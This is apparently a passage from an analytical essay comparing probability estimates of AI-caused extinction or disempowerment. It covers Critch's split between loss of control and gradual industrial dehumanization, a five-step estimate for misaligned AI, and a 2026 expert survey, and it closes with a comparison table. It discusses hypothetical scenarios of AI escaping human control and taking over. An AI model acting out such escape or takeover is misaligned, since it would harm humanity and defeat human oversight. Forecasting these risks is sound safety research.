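In 2024, Critch split his estimate by route, including one that is explicitly multipolar. He put a 35% chance on humanity losing control of one of the first few AGI systems and going extinct as a result. He put another 50% on what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI until pollution, the loss of resources or armed conflict kills everyone. That leaves a 15% chance of survival. He expected most of the deaths to occur before 2050.

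A reader asked whether the two routes assumed different levels of AI capability, and Critch explained in the comments how he separated them:

- If a loss-of-control event causes extinction, the future counts towards the 35%.
- This is still true if the event causes extinction by way of industrial dehumanization.
- If no such event happens and people die out through industrial dehumanization anyway, the future counts towards the 50%.

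This rule prevents double counting because it attributes extinction to industrial dehumanization only if a loss-of-control event did not cause it. Critch said he used the word "additional" for this reason, since people don't normally add the probabilities of overlapping events.

Some futures are still hard to classify under the rule. Suppose machines run nearly all industry by 2036 and nobody can reverse this. A newly built AI then escapes and kills everyone. Going by Critch's reply, the deaths would count as loss of control, but his 35% covers only the first few AGI systems. If he left such futures out of both the 35% and the 50%, his total would be too low. This future would count as gradual loss if it were classified by its first irreversible step.

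The same reader also wondered why people who had solved the control problem would die out through slow industrial change. The reader thought it more likely that somebody would kill everyone quickly with the new technology, on purpose or by accident. Critch gives survival 15%, so his 85% must already include those deaths. They could fall under industrial dehumanization, which includes armed conflict, but then some of its 50 points would belong under "human misuse or war" and the gradual route would account for fewer than 50.

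Critch's estimates imply that industrial dehumanization has a 77% chance of causing extinction if a loss of control doesn't cause it first. He gives a 35% chance of extinction from a loss of control, which leaves 65%, and 50 of those 65 points end in extinction anyway. If people prevented every loss of control, and the futures they saved were as risky as the rest, his total would fall only from 85% to 77%. Someone who accepts the 35% but thinks a 77% risk is too high would have to reject the 50%.

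Critch's estimate is the clearest example here of a multipolar route raising a total. Someone who had considered only loss of control would go from 35% to 85% after coming to agree with him about industrial dehumanization. This increase isn't quite the effect of dropping the singleton requirement, because an AI could escape human control and cause extinction without first ruling the world. His total covers only extinction, so his probability of disempowerment must be at least 85%.

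Critch's 35% and the 5.7% in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* are both labeled "loss of control", but they cover different outcomes and shouldn't be compared directly. The essay counts Critch's story of automated companies as loss of control, while Critch treats the same kind of process as a separate danger. The essay's figure also includes catastrophes short of extinction. The two estimates would still be far apart after correcting for these differences.

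### More recent estimates

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog split his estimate in *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review published within a few months of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised the review as substantive in a reply but disputed parts of it.

Bentham's Bulldog gives misaligned AI a 2.6% chance of killing or disempowering everyone. He multiplies five probabilities, each of which assumes the earlier steps:

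1. People build superintelligent AI that pursues goals (90%).
2. Ordinary training leaves it catastrophically misaligned (30%).
3. Better alignment methods fail too (30%).
4. No near-miss frightens people into shutting it down (40%).
5. It is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

Besides his 2.6% for misaligned AI, he gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. If the two don't overlap, as "other" suggests, they add up to about 10.6%, and misaligned AI accounts for a quarter of that. Someone who had considered only misalignment would go from 2.6% to about 10.6% by including both. But the split is between misaligned AI and other dangers from AI, and either could involve one powerful actor or many.

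The 2.6% estimate might still depend on one system dominating if he imagined a single AI at step 5. Many AIs together might be certain to disempower everyone even if one alone could fail, but raising step 5 to 100% would increase the result only to 3.2%. The number of AIs could matter much more at the alignment steps, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. If steps 2 and 3 were both 50%, the result would be 7.2%.

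Bentham's Bulldog anticipates being accused of the multiple stage fallacy. He replies that he estimated each step assuming the earlier protections had failed, and that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. A reader objected instead that errors in the five numbers are probably correlated, so if he is too optimistic about one step, he may be too optimistic about them all.

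Suppose he gave equal weight to his own five numbers and to a hypothetical, more pessimistic set of 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 90%. His own numbers multiply to 2.6% and the pessimistic ones to 17.5%, so his estimate should be the average, about 10%. Uncertainty about the five numbers could therefore raise the total as much as including his whole estimate for misuse would, without adding any routes.

Another reader thought ordinary training might produce AIs that care slightly about people. Such AIs might let humanity live but keep nearly all the power. If Bentham's Bulldog counted these futures as successful alignment, his 2.6% estimate would be much too low for disempowerment, though it could still be right for extinction.

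The most recent survey gives only a total probability and does not split it by route. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the mean was 34.1% and the median was 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%.

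The question didn't mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would lose power permanently. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's humans were gone. Anyone comparing the 25% with another estimate would first have to guess which futures each person had in mind.

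The organisers asked about routes in another part of the survey, but only to learn where resources should go. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought each route was. Someone could think takeover by misaligned AI is 20% likely and human takeover 5% likely, and still want to spend the next million on human takeover because few people work on it.

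The group was also far from representative. One critic said the organisers had chosen people partly for their views and had recommended memos that argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had mostly determined which memos were most popular, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

In the discussion that followed, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes about how many people would die in a takeover. Greenblatt's definition of takeover doesn't require a singleton, so this estimate can't show how much of the risk depends on one either.

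None of these estimates gives separate probabilities of humans losing power with and without a dominant system, and such forecasts seem to be rare. One difficulty is that nobody could reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction. Forecasters could instead predict whether the leading AI developer will be more than a year ahead of its closest rival on a given date. Their predictions would help estimate the probability of a dominant system, but estimating the danger without one would still require judgment.

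### What each estimate supports

| Estimate | Can it show a higher total? | Do its categories overlap? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, published in 2021 | No, it divides a catastrophe that respondents assume has happened | Possibly, since the descriptions exclude only some overlaps | In 2020, specialists on average gave a fast takeover by a single AI about a sixth of the blame |
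| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, 2023 | No for AI catastrophes as a whole, which it fixes at 26% | No, mixed cases count as loss of control | One set of guesses that divides AI catastrophes about evenly between unipolar and multipolar worlds |
| Christiano, 2023 | Yes, from 22% to 46% | No, but the 9% for extinction may include wars that people recover from | Catastrophes without an AI takeover can double a total, whether or not takeover needs a singleton |
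| Critch, 2024 | Yes, from 35% to 85% | No, under the rule in his reply | One person's view that a gradual, multipolar route adds 50 points to the risk of extinction |
| *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 or early 2026 | Yes, from 2.6% to about 10.6% | Apparently not | One person's view that misaligned AI is a smaller danger than other AI catastrophes |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | No, it has only one total | It has no categories | A median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, in a selected group |
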